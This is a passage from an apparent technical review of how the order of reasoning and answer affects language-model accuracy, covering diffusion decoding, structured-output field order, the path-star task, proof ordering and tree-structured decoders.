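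On GSM8K, they report that answering first lowered accuracy by 67% for Qwen, 46% for Dream and 4% for LLaDA. They call these drops relative, but the figures seem to mix relative drops with percentage points. Qwen scored about 23% when it answered first and, according to their chart, about 90% when it reasoned first. That is a drop of 67 percentage points, or nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Dream's 46 is also in percentage points, but LLaDA's 4% is a relative drop, equal to only 2 points.

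LLaDA's accuracy was stable across the two orders but not especially high. When it answered first, it got about 55% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 23% for Qwen answering first and 90% for Qwen reasoning first. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaDA scored about 20% in either order, and Qwen scored about 15% when it answered first. A user who can choose the format would do better with Qwen reasoning first.

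In these benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from the order or from the difficulty of the problem. Yu and colleagues therefore built ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems. In each problem, three or four numbers are scattered through about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7". The model has to find the numbers and put them into one of four formulas, which range from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W.

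They also changed the order in which LLaDA fills its blanks. The table gives accuracy on ReasonOrderQA, with the difference in percentage points.

| Model and generation order | Reasoning first | Answer first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| LLaDA-8B, random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |

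With confidence decoding, LLaDA's relative drop is 17%. This is more than the 14% maximum that the paper's abstract gives for diffusion models, but much less than Qwen's 68%.

### When LLaDA fixes its answer

Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's stability to its lower confidence in harder answers. The model gave its predicted answer tokens an average probability of about 0.99 for the easiest formula and about 0.55 for the hardest. Under confidence decoding, a difficult answer therefore stays blank while the model writes the reasoning below it. The next table shows the average step, out of 256, at which LLaDA had filled in the whole answer.

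| Formula | Left to right | Most confident first | Accuracy, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 | 99% |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 | 1% |

LLaDA did delay its answers, but the delay did not always help. It waited longest on the hardest formula but solved only 1 of its 109 problems. For (X + Y) × Z, it settled on correct answers after about 30 steps on average, and on wrong ones later. So a long delay can also mean that the model never works out the answer.

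The comparison with left-to-right filling gives a better idea of what the delay contributes. When LLaDA filled in text from left to right, it had to settle the answer within the first 10 to 13 steps, and its answer-first accuracy fell from 57.3% to 47.2%. That still left it 18 points ahead of Qwen, a lead the delay can't explain because there was no delay in this test. Some other difference between the two models must be responsible, perhaps in how their developers trained them.

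### When diffusion models answer too soon

Yu and colleagues identify two conditions under which LLaDA's advantage weakens. One occurs when the answer looks about as easy as the reasoning that leads to it. For X + Y − Z, the model's confidence in the answer was nearly as high as its confidence in the three numbers it had to find, so it filled in the answer early, and its accuracy hardly improved after step 20. For (X + Y) × Z, finding the numbers was much easier than multiplying them, so the model found them first, and its accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to 35% at the end.

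The other condition is a long response. With 64 blanks, LLaDA's internal predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 11 steps, whichever formula it had to use. With 256 blanks, this took up to 87 steps, and accuracy stopped improving earlier. This is a drawback because difficult problems need more room for reasoning. Dream's large drop suggests that training matters too, since a diffusion model that starts from autoregressive weights may keep some of their dependence on order.

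Diffusion models can also fix the answer too early, even when the reasoning comes first on the page. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded when each token became permanent. On MATH-500 with 512 blanks, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before most of the reasoning in 73.9% of responses. Letting the model fill only the 16 positions starting at the first blank raised accuracy by 8.1 points. On GSM8K, telling a model to think step by step raised the share of responses with an early answer from 15.9% to 24.5%.

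LLaDA-8B did better in these tests when it had more blanks to fill. With 1,024 blanks, it fixed only 2% of its reasoning tokens after the answer, and the restriction added just 0.4 points. Its unrestricted accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 20% with 256 blanks to 34.8% with 1,024. Yu and colleagues used 256 blanks, so LLaDA's low scores in their experiments are partly due to the short limit.

To test whether answering early lowers accuracy, Yeom and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into questions with four options and reserved a blank for the answer's letter. When they kept the models from filling that blank for the first half of the steps, LLaDA-8B's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, and Dream's from 55.3% to 69.7%. Keeping a blank in the reasoning empty for the same time had little effect, with accuracies of 87.5% and 55.8%, so the gain comes from delaying the answer specifically.

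### The order of fields in structured output

Tam and colleagues found that models from 2023 and 2024 often reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. This was at least partly because the models sometimes wrote the answer before the reasoning, and so answered without a chain of thought. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answer before the reason in every response when using JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON.

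Kurt replied to the study in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which develops software for structured output. One of the study's JSON prompts told Llama-3-8B to use "the tool" but mentioned neither JSON nor any fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the format, with the reasoning field first. With this prompt, the model got 77% of the last-letter problems right when the software enforced the format and 73% when it did not. The company has an interest in this result, but the fault in the original prompt is clear.

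Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, tested this directly by giving GPT-4o reasoning questions from the benchmark LiveBench and changing only the order of the reasoning and answer fields. Accuracy was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. Each figure is uncertain by about 11 points, but both formats used the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

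A developer may not notice which order the model writes the fields in. According to *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically, so "answer" came before "reasoning" even when the prompt asked for the reverse order, and accuracy fell. A user on Google's developer forum reported the same problem with "choice" and "rationale".

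Order matters less when a task needs few written steps. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* reports a test in which four OpenAI models named the styles of paintings. Swapping the reasoning and answer fields changed accuracy by less than 2 points. In a harder version, the models had to turn the style into a number and pick a string of the matching length. GPT-4.1 mini improved from 3.9% to 10.2% with the reasoning first, but the other three models changed by less than 2 points. No model got more than 11% right, so this version is weak evidence about the effect of order.

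Results on images are also mixed. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. For contradictions, the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2% when it wrote the explanation first and 52.1% when it wrote the answer first. The order made almost no difference for the other two labels.

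On another task, the model had to match a caption to one of two images. Explaining before answering raised accuracy from 42.5% to 71.5% when the first image was correct, but lowered it from 82.5% to 55.5% when the second was correct. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.5%, so the order mainly changed which image the model preferred.

Reasoning before answering can make answers less accurate. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that picks out statements about an image. Moving the answer ahead of the reasoning changed 39 of its 500 predictions, including 29 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The system's developers had suspected that writing about a wrong option can lead a model to choose it. Written reasoning helps when it contains work that the answer needs, but here it may have added mostly distractions.

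### What the format costs when reasoning comes first

Structured output can lower accuracy even when the reasoning field comes first. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six models with public weights on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Their formats put the reasoning before the answer, but requesting a format without enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 points on average. Structured responses were usually shorter than free ones, and models changed correct answers to wrong ones most often when the length changed greatly. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average.

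Haiku did much worse in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), which used harder mathematics and a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. Its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and quadrupling its token limit did not eliminate the drop. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%.

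The worst format in Fan's tests was a forced function call, in which the model has to fill in the inputs of a program. GPT-4o mini wrote these inputs with no reasoning before them, and its accuracy fell to 10%, from 60% without a required format. When Fan made the call optional, the model used it on only 8 of the 100 problems, and its overall accuracy was 57%.

### Thinking before the visible answer

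Reasoning models avoid the problem by writing two texts. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 first write their thoughts between two special markers, then write the response that the user sees (*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, 2025). For Eliza's pay, the model can work out 460 in its thoughts and copy it into the answer field, even if that field comes first in the response. The model still writes from left to right, but the response's format no longer determines when it does the arithmetic.

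Lee and colleagues measured how much asking for a format still lowers accuracy when a model thinks first. Without thinking, asking for a format changed average accuracy by between −11 and +3 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. With thinking, most of the loss disappeared, and the change was between −3 and +8 points compared with free responses that also followed thinking. The reasoning field came first in both cases, so these figures measure the effect of the format, not the effect of putting the answer before the reasoning.

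Escriva's parity trees come closer to testing order. With thinking on, Opus still made far more mistakes in prefix than in postfix. The remaining effect should be smaller for ordinary answers, because a word problem usually has one number to copy, while a tree has many labels to rearrange.

A model without a thinking mode can get much the same benefit by solving the problem in ordinary prose and then converting the solution in a second pass. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of what Haiku had lost to JSON and 87% of what GPT-4o mini had lost. Lee and colleagues found that a second pass significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and made 2 worse. This requires a second call to the model and roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second call by letting the model write freely until it produces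 a trigger token, after which the software enforces the format.

Thinking would help less if models settled on an answer at the start and spent the rest of their reasoning defending it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reports that the first step of the reasoning affects the conclusion more than any other. But *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that three open models committed to their final solution gradually, over much of the reasoning. On average, commitment rose by 11 to 44 points around the first solution a model tried. The puzzles in this study had several correct solutions, so the models had more to decide than in a problem like Eliza's.

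Even with thinking switched off, a model may reason before it answers. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that six models often did so in their visible text. They did it least for yes-or-no questions, more for multiple choice and most for open questions. Comparing a model with thinking on and off can therefore underestimate the benefit of reasoning first, unless researchers check where the answer appears or force the model to begin with it.

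## Proofs and paths whose first step depends on the last

A model that reasons before it answers still has to write its reasoning in some order. Each step of a proof follows from given facts or earlier conclusions, so a proof is a tree, with the facts at the leaves and the final conclusion at the root. A proof is easiest to check when each step comes after the steps it depends on. But a proof can be hard to write in that order, because the reason for choosing the first step may not be clear until the last.

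### A proof tree as a chain of thought

Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025), in *MathGAP*, generated word problems from proof trees, which let them control the size and shape of each proof. One problem gives five facts and asks how many apples Sam has:

1. Isabella has 17 apples.
2. Lucy has 10 more apples than Isabella.
3. John has 11 apples.
4. Emily has 19 apples.
5. Lucy's lead over Sam is the same as Emily's lead over John.

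The proof tree has three conclusions above these facts:

```
                    Sam has 19
                 /       |       \
      Lucy has 27   Emily leads   fact 5
        /    \       John by 8
   fact 1   fact 2    /    \
                 fact 3   fact 4
```

The program that makes the problems builds such a tree from the root down. It picks a final conclusion and a rule that could have led to it, then does the same for each premise of that rule until the tree is large enough. The leaves become the text of the problem. To write a solution, the program visits the tree in post-order, so each conclusion appears as soon as all its premises have appeared. In one example, Lucy has 17 + 10 = 27 apples, Emily has 19 − 11 = 8 more than John, and so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19. A pre-order traversal would start with Sam's 19 apples, putting the answer before the reasoning.

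The depth of a proof is the longest distance from the root to a fact, and its width is the number of facts, so this proof has depth 2 and width 5. Opedal and colleagues call a proof linear if each step uses at most one earlier conclusion. The apple proof is nonlinear because its last step uses two, Lucy's 27 and Emily's lead of 8. In a linear proof, the model can use each conclusion in the next step. Here, after finding the 27, the model has to work out the 8 before it can use either, and in a larger tree many more steps can separate a conclusion from its use.

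The researchers tested five models, including Llama3-70B and GPT-4o, on sets of 400 problems. On linear proofs, accuracy generally fell as depth rose from 6 to 10, although Llama3-70B stayed almost perfect. For all but the two GPT models, wide proofs were usually harder than deep ones with the same number of facts. This is surprising because each wide proof had only one step, which added up the fruit of 7 to 11 people. The models may have had the same trouble adding many numbers that Baeumel and colleagues found in small models.

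Nonlinear proofs were the hardest, and the accuracy of all five models on them fell towards zero between depths 3 and 6. A nonlinear proof of depth 3 has 10 facts, as many as a linear proof of depth 9, but the models usually did much worse on the nonlinear one. Some of the difference may come from facts like the fifth one above, which compare two differences and occur only in the nonlinear problems. The models made mistakes on these facts, but also when they needed a conclusion from further back.

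Reasoning models did better if they could write enough tokens. A nonlinear problem of depth 7 has 170 facts and takes 127 steps. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 0.25% of these problems when it could write at most 4,096 tokens, and 76.5% when it could write 10,000.

In all these problems, the facts appeared in the order the solution uses them. Moving one fact to the front of a linear problem lowered the accuracy of all five models, which often went wrong at the step that needed the moved fact. Opedal and colleagues then shuffled all the facts in 100 problems of depth 7. Even with 25,000 tokens, o1-preview solved only 5% of them and DeepSeek-R1 11%. Both models could write the steps in any order, but they had to search 170 sentences for facts that belong together. Newer models may do much better, since o1-preview dates from 2024 and R1 from January 2025.

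### A path with one hard step

In these problems, the solution uses every fact. A model has a different kind of difficulty when most of the facts are irrelevant and only the goal shows which ones matter. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task to isolate it. A path-star graph has a start node in the centre and several arms of equal length. Here is a small one with three arms:

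```
        8 → 2 → 7
      /
    5 → 9 → 1 → 3
      \
        6 → 0 → 4
```

The prompt replaces the drawing with a shuffled list of its connections, such as 9→1, 6→0, 8→2 and 2→7, followed by the start node, 5, and a goal at the end of one arm, say 7. The model has to write the path from start to goal, 5 8 2 7.

The step from 5 to 8 is the hard one, because three connections leave the 5 and nothing near the start shows which one leads to 7. After the 8, only one connection leaves each node, so the rest of the path is easy. A person would probably begin at the goal, 7. Only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and only 5 leads to 8, so the path read backwards is 7 2 8 5. A left-to-right model has to do all this internally before it writes the 8.

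Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of one size and tested them on new graphs of the same size. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large, which was pretrained on ordinary text. Each path has five nodes, including the start. For "first step alone", the researchers trained a separate model to write only the first node after the start.

| Arms | Guessing | First step alone | Whole path | Whole path, written backwards |
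|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.2% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 18.9% | 19.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 99.9% |

The models that wrote forwards did no better than guessing an arm. Those that wrote backwards were almost always right, because the next node to write is then the only one that leads to the node just written. Writing the digits of a sum in reverse is the same remedy, but the effect is larger here. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, also failed when they wrote forwards, but succeeded when they wrote backwards on all the graphs in the table except those with 20 arms.

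### How correct prefixes teach a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame a training method called teacher forcing. The model predicts each token of a correct text from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. When the model learns to predict the 2 in 5 8 2 7, it already has the 8 as input, so it can find the connection that starts with 8 and copy the other end. This shortcut works for every node after the 8 and requires no knowledge of the goal.

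They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check that models use it, they wrote the first node of a randomly chosen arm into the answer and let the model continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, GPT-2 Large followed the chosen arm to its end more than 99% of the time, whether or not that arm led to the goal.

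Once a model has learned the shortcut, it has little more to learn from the later nodes. It can then learn to trace an arm back from the goal only by predicting the first step, where it gets no credit for a partial solution. Suppose tracing an arm takes four operations, with ten candidates for each. If the model got feedback on each operation, it would have to try at most 4 × 10 = 40 candidates. If it only learns whether the final result is right, it may have to try all 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. In general, with c candidates for each of l operations, the maximum rises from c · l to c^l.

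Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge a gap in this argument. In a path-star graph, every step is the same operation, finding the node that leads to the current one. A model inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten candidates to try. The models in the experiments did not find this solution, but the exponential argument doesn't fully explain why.

The researchers also tried replacing the correct earlier nodes of the path with dummy tokens during training, so the model had to work out every node from the graph and the goal. GPT-2 Large then solved 99.9% of graphs with two arms, 99.0% with five and 97.8% with ten. It learned the nodes near the goal first, which is consistent with tracing the path backwards. So a left-to-right model can hold a whole path internally before writing any of it. But the method failed completely with 20 arms, and with two arms of 20 nodes each. Among the models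 trained from scratch, only the transformer succeeded, and only on the smallest graphs.

In the path-star task, the model goes wrong at the first step. When the researchers supplied that step correctly, a small model made hardly any mistakes, even on paths of 40 nodes. This failure differs from the one that critics of left-to-right models more often describe, in which small errors add up over many steps. For example, if a model gets 1% of tokens wrong, a text of 200 tokens contains a mistake about 87% of the time.

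Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that checking the output and backtracking cannot repair such a model, because it never learned the right first step. Checking would still help in this task, because a program could reject a path that ends at the wrong node and generate another. With d arms, it would need about d attempts. But if a task had k choices like this in a row and the program could check only the final result, it would need about d^k attempts.

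### Whether standard training can learn the task

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but found that it depended on how the prompt presents the graph. When the prompt gave the start and goal first and kept each arm's connections together, left-to-right models learned the task in all 11 training runs for each number of arms from two to five. When the individual connections were shuffled, they failed in every run. But keeping the arms together makes the task much easier, because the first node of an arm is always the same number of positions before its last.

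The same paper includes a proof that a left-to-right transformer can solve the shuffled version if it has enough layers for the length of the arms. Such a model needs different rules depending on whether the next connection comes earlier or later in the prompt, because information can flow only from left to right. An encoder-only model, in which every position can use information from every other, learned the shuffled task in nearly all runs, but only with more layers and with training batches that repeated each graph with a different goal.

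Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got left-to-right models to learn the shuffled task as well. Several separate changes to the training made this possible on small graphs:

- hiding part of the correct prefix
- naming a random node of the correct arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
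- training on graphs whose arms have side branches
- rewarding the model for ranking all the remaining nodes of the path above other nodes

All but the last keep the usual method of predicting one next token. The proposed explanation for their success is that each change adds easier versions of the same problem. For instance, if the prompt in the example names 8 as the goal, the model only has to copy the 8 as its first step. If it names 2, the model has to trace one connection back, and if it names 7, two connections. A model can learn these versions in turn, but the original task contains only the longest one. Frydenlund argues that the shortcut alone does not explain the failure, because it is still available when the training data mix arms of different lengths.

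Another experiment casts doubt on whether the task tests planning. Models had to list the first and last node of each arm before writing the path. They learned which nodes were first and last but usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the whole task. Matching them involves no choice, since the model only has to follow an arm from one end to the other. The difficulty therefore seems to be following several connections internally before writing a single token, much like evaluating several operations of an expression at once.

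These replies greatly narrow the original claim but do not refute the experiment. Even with a constant supply of new examples, ordinary training on the original task failed on graphs with only nine nodes. None of the changes worked on much larger graphs, and the results were sensitive to details. When Frydenlund kept the original set-up and changed only which node the prompt named, 3 of 20 runs succeeded. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also treats next-token training as the obstacle, calling the task "a minimal textbook adversarial example to next-token learning".

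Some training objectives do better than next-token prediction. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a model trained to predict several tokens ahead solved small path-star graphs that a model trained on next-token prediction could not. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every graph shape tested for a model trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token.

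So next-token training can fail on a simple task when correct prefixes make most tokens easy and the data contain no simpler versions of the hard step. How often this happens in ordinary text is much less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that this failure could keep models from learning to plan the plot of a story. A writer may need to know in advance that a traitor is really a double agent, but a model in training can predict the betrayal from the events already on the page. They did not test this idea or very large models. Real stories and proofs vary in length and difficulty, the kind of variety that made the path-star task learnable.

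### The order of checking and the order of discovery

Written proofs often have the same problem as the path-star task, because the choice of an early step depends on a later one. An, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, give the example of proving that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive. A textbook might write:

```
x² + 4x + 5 = x² + 4x + 4 + 1
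            = (x + 2)² + 1
A square is never negative, so the sum is at least 1.
```

Each line follows from the one before, so the proof is easy to check. But a student may wonder why anyone would split the 5 into 4 + 1, because the reason is in the last line. Someone who starts with the idea of using a square will look for one in the expression, and x² + 4x needs a 4 to complete it.

An and colleagues call an order intuitively sequential if everything that helps to find a step comes before it. In the example, the fact about squares would come first, then (x + 2)² + 1, then the split of the 5. This order follows the dependencies for finding the proof, while the textbook's order follows those for checking it. An and colleagues argue that models should train on proofs in the order of discovery, because next-token training cannot use a later step to help explain an earlier one.

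They tested this on theorems of propositional logic, which concerns statements built from words such as "and", "or" and "implies". The proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A Lean proof can consist of commands called tactics, and after each tactic Lean computes a state, which records what is left to prove. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B on 20,000 theorems whose proofs had three to five tactics, one with the tactics and states in their original order and the other with them in reverse. On 1,000 new theorems, the copy trained on the original order did 20 percent better when the researchers counted only whether the tactics proved the theorem. They report an 11 percent gain in proof success, apparently on a stricter measure that also required correct states.

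The other task was to multiply two four-digit numbers and prove the result. The first step of each proof splits the numbers by place value, so that 2345 becomes 2 × 1000 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 1. The researchers trained models on a million examples in each of three orders:

| Order of the training text | Result on new problems |
|---|---|
| Problem, steps, answer | learned fastest |
| Problem, reversed steps, answer | a few correct, late in training |
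| Problem, answer, reversed steps | 0% correct |

The results were similar for Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B and a Gemma-2B that started from random parameters. Habits from pretraining therefore can't be the main cause.

The models that wrote the answer first were also slow to learn how to split the numbers, although the split depends only on the problem. An and colleagues think the models at first used the answer and the later steps, which came before the split in the reversed text, to predict it, and took time to learn to ignore them. A model trained first on reversed steps also learned the normal order more slowly afterward than a model that had not seen them.

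Both experiments compare a good order with its complete reversal, an order nobody would publish. They show that order can matter a lot in training, but they don't measure how much worse models do when trained on textbook proofs. To show that the problem occurs in real mathematics, An and colleagues list nine proofs, from the first two chapters of Gerald Folland's graduate textbook on real analysis, that name the key lemma only after the steps that prepare for it. They report this as 17.3% of the theorems with nontrivial proofs, but nine of the 57 theorems they count is 15.8%. The share also depends on their judgement of which idea a mathematician would have had first.

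### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Forward reasoning starts from the known facts and derives conclusions until it reaches the goal. Backward reasoning starts from the goal and asks what would be enough to prove it. Take the theorem that if "A and B" is true, then "B and A" is true. The two methods might produce these proofs:

| Step | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We know A and B. | We want B and A. |
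| 2 | So B is true. | It is enough to prove B and to prove A. |
| 3 | So A is true. | B follows from A and B. |
| 4 | So B and A is true. | A follows from A and B. |

Both columns contain the same tree, which the forward proof writes from the bottom up and the backward proof from the top down. Every forward step is valid as soon as it is written, but many useless steps would be valid too. For example, "A and B" also implies "A and A", as well as "A or C" for any statement C. In the backward proof, the form of the goal suggests the first step, because a natural way to prove an "and" statement is to prove both halves. However, a backward step remains unproved until the writer has proved everything it relies on.

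In Lean, tactics mostly work backwards, since each one turns the current goal into whatever remains to be proved. The order that worked best for the logic theorems therefore runs from the root down. In the multiplication task, the best order runs from the leaves up, starting with the digits and ending with the product. An and colleagues call both orders intuitively sequential. In both, each step comes after whatever is needed to choose or compute it.

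The better direction is often the one with fewer choices. If each step offers b possibilities and a proof has n steps, a blind search may have to try up to b^n sequences. In a path-star graph, you have to choose between arms only when going forwards. If every arrow were reversed, so that several arms led from different starting points to one goal, going forwards would be easier. The apple problem is easy to solve forwards because its few facts already come in a useful order. With hundreds of irrelevant facts, it would help to start from Sam and look for facts that mention him.

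Backward reasoning also involves difficult choices. One can prove B by proving A and that A implies B, but B alone does not show which A to use. For example, a writer who wants to show that x² + 4x + 5 is positive could complete the square or find the minimum with calculus. Once the writer decides to use a square, the fact that squares are never negative determines the algebra, which then runs forwards from the given expression. Many proofs mix the two directions in this way, so neither a purely top-down nor a purely bottom-up order would put every step after its reasons.

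A model that works on a proof before writing the final version can find the steps in one order and present them in another. It can try a lemma, abandon it, prove the last part before the first, and then arrange the steps so that a reader can check them. By November 2026, models that draft, revise and use proof checkers had proved major open theorems, including VP ≠ VNP, so the order of a finished proof doesn't prevent such models from finding it. The path-star models couldn't do this preliminary work, because the first node they wrote was already part of the answer.

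Lean makes it easy to work this way. A proof can contain the word "sorry" in place of a missing part, and Lean will accept the rest with a warning. A model can therefore state lemmas without proof, check that the theorem follows from them, and prove them afterwards. It still writes each draft from left to right, but it can fill in the gaps in any order.

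## Decoders that build equations, logical forms and programs as trees

A model that writes an equation, a proof or a program as text has to flatten a tree into a sequence. From 2016 on, researchers also built models that produce the tree itself. In these models, an encoder turns the input sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder builds the tree from them. Some decoders start at the root and others at the leaves, so their results help compare top-down with bottom-up generation. General language models have since displaced most of these systems, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

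### A logical form, level by level

Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, translated questions into logical forms, which are formal queries that a computer can run against a database. One of their examples asks for flights that leave Dallas after 4 p.m.:

```
lambda $0 e (and (> (departure_time $0) 1600:ti) (from $0 dallas:ci))
```

Here $0 stands for the flight, and the two conditions after "and" concern its departure time and origin. A decoder that writes this line from left to right has to keep track of the open brackets. Dong and Lapata's tree decoder, SEQ2TREE, writes one level of brackets at a time. It writes a placeholder, shown here as □, for each nested bracketed part and fills it in later.

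| Level | What the decoder writes |
|---|---|
| 1 | lambda $0 e □ |
| 2 | and □ □ |
| 3 | > □ 1600:ti (first placeholder); from $0 dallas:ci (second placeholder) |
| 4 | departure_time $0 |

To fill a placeholder, the decoder starts from the internal state it had when it wrote that placeholder, and it receives this state again at every step. The brackets always match because each filled placeholder gets exactly one pair. The order is strictly top-down, so the decoder writes "and" before either condition, and it writes the second condition without information about what is inside the first. This order does little harm here because the decoder has access to the whole question throughout.

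Dong and Lapata compared SEQ2TREE with a decoder that writes the same logical forms as strings. SEQ2TREE got 90.0% of questions about job listings right, compared with 87.1% for the string decoder. On US geography, the scores were 87.1% and 84.6%, and on flights 84.6% and 84.2%. The test sets held 140, 200 and 450 questions, so the leads were about four, five and two questions. Attention to the words of the question made a larger difference, since both decoders lost between 6 and 12 points on each of the three sets without it.

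### Grammar rules for code

SEQ2TREE has to learn the grammar of its output from examples, and it can break the rules. Yin and Neubig (2017), in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation*, built Python's grammar into the decoder. For example, the instruction to sort my_list in descending order is sorted(my_list, reverse=True) in Python. The decoder first applies a rule that turns the current node into a function call, with places for the function, its arguments and its named settings. It then fills these places in order, writing "sorted", copying "my_list" from the instruction, and adding the setting reverse=True.

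At each node, the decoder can choose only among the rules that fit that type of node, so every finished tree is a grammatical program. The chain rule still gives the program's probability as a product of conditional probabilities, but each factor is now the probability of choosing a grammar rule or a piece of a name. The decoder finishes each branch before starting the next, so it visits the tree in pre-order.

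Yin and Neubig tested the decoder on programs for cards in the game HearthStone and on single lines of code from the web framework Django. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference program exactly.

| System | HearthStone | Django |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best system, writing text | 4.5% | 62.3% |
| SEQ2TREE, adapted for rare words | 13.6% | 39.4% |
| Grammar-rule decoder | 16.2% | 71.6% |

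SEQ2TREE broke the grammar in 21.2% of its HearthStone trees and 10.9% of its Django trees. But grammar does not explain the whole improvement, because the Django score of Yin and Neubig's decoder fell from 71.6% to 32.3% when they removed its ability to copy words from the instruction. The HearthStone results are uncertain because the test set had only 66 cards.

A grammatical program can still do the wrong thing. For a card that should destroy every minion on the board except one chosen at random, the decoder wrote a program that destroys them all.

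### Splitting a goal into smaller goals

*A Goal-Driven Tree-Structured Neural Model for Math Word Problems* (Xie and Sun, 2019) describes a solver for school word problems that gives each node of the equation tree a goal vector. *Learning by Fixing* (2020) describes the procedure in detail. The root's goal comes from the problem text. At each node, the solver uses the goal to find the relevant words and then predicts a token. If the token is a number, the node is finished. If it is an operator, the solver splits the goal into two sub-goals, one for each operand, and continues with the left one.

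The solver completes the left subtree before it sets the goal for the right one. *Heterogeneous Line Graph Transformer for Math Word Problems* (2022) explains that the solver summarizes the finished left subtree in a vector, which it can use to set the right goal. In Knuth's terms, the goals are inherited attributes and the summaries are synthesized attributes, so goals pass down the tree and summaries pass up it, although the solver writes the nodes from the top down.

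On Math23K, a collection of Chinese primary-school problems, Xie and Sun report 74.3% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for an earlier combination of several models that wrote strings. Without the summaries of finished subtrees, which pass information up the tree, their solver reached only 70.0%, so most of its lead over the earlier system depended on them.

The design became the basis of many later solvers, and *Foundation of Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, calls it the most famous tree-based decoder. He and Xiao (2022), in *Goal selection and feedback for solving math word problems*, show how it can fail. A parking lot holds 48 cars and motorcycles, with 172 wheels in total. Each car has 4 wheels and each motorcycle, in this problem, has 3. How many motorcycles are there? If all 48 vehicles were cars, they would have 192 wheels, 20 too many. Replacing a car with a motorcycle removes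 one wheel, so the answer is

(48 × 4 − 172) ÷ (4 − 3) = 20.

The goal-driven solver wrote (48 × 4 − 172) ÷ 3, which is not a whole number. According to He and Xiao, the solver chose the ÷ at the root to divide the total number of motorcycle wheels by 3, but then switched to counting the surplus wheels in the left subtree. The right sub-goal still followed the original plan. The solver had a summary of the tokens on the left, but the summary did not show that the plan had changed.

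The ÷ itself was correct, but the model fixed its purpose too early, which is a subtler kind of premature commitment. He and Xiao's own decoder updates all earlier goals after every token and lets each new goal draw on any of them. They report that this helps most with long equations.

### Joining subtrees from the leaves up

*SmBoP* (Rubin and Berant, 2020) builds queries in the opposite direction. It translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For one of the paper's questions, "What are the names of actors older than 60?", the reference query takes the names from the actor table where age ≥ 60.

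The system first chooses 30 possible leaves, half of them table and column names and half of them values from the question. It then scores all the larger subtrees it can make from these, keeps the best 30, and repeats. If a subtree is not needed yet, the system can carry it over unchanged.

| Height | Subtrees the query needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | name, actor, age, 60 |
| 1 | age ≥ 60; name and actor carried over |
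| 2 | the rows of actor where age ≥ 60; name carried over |
| 3 | the names in those rows |

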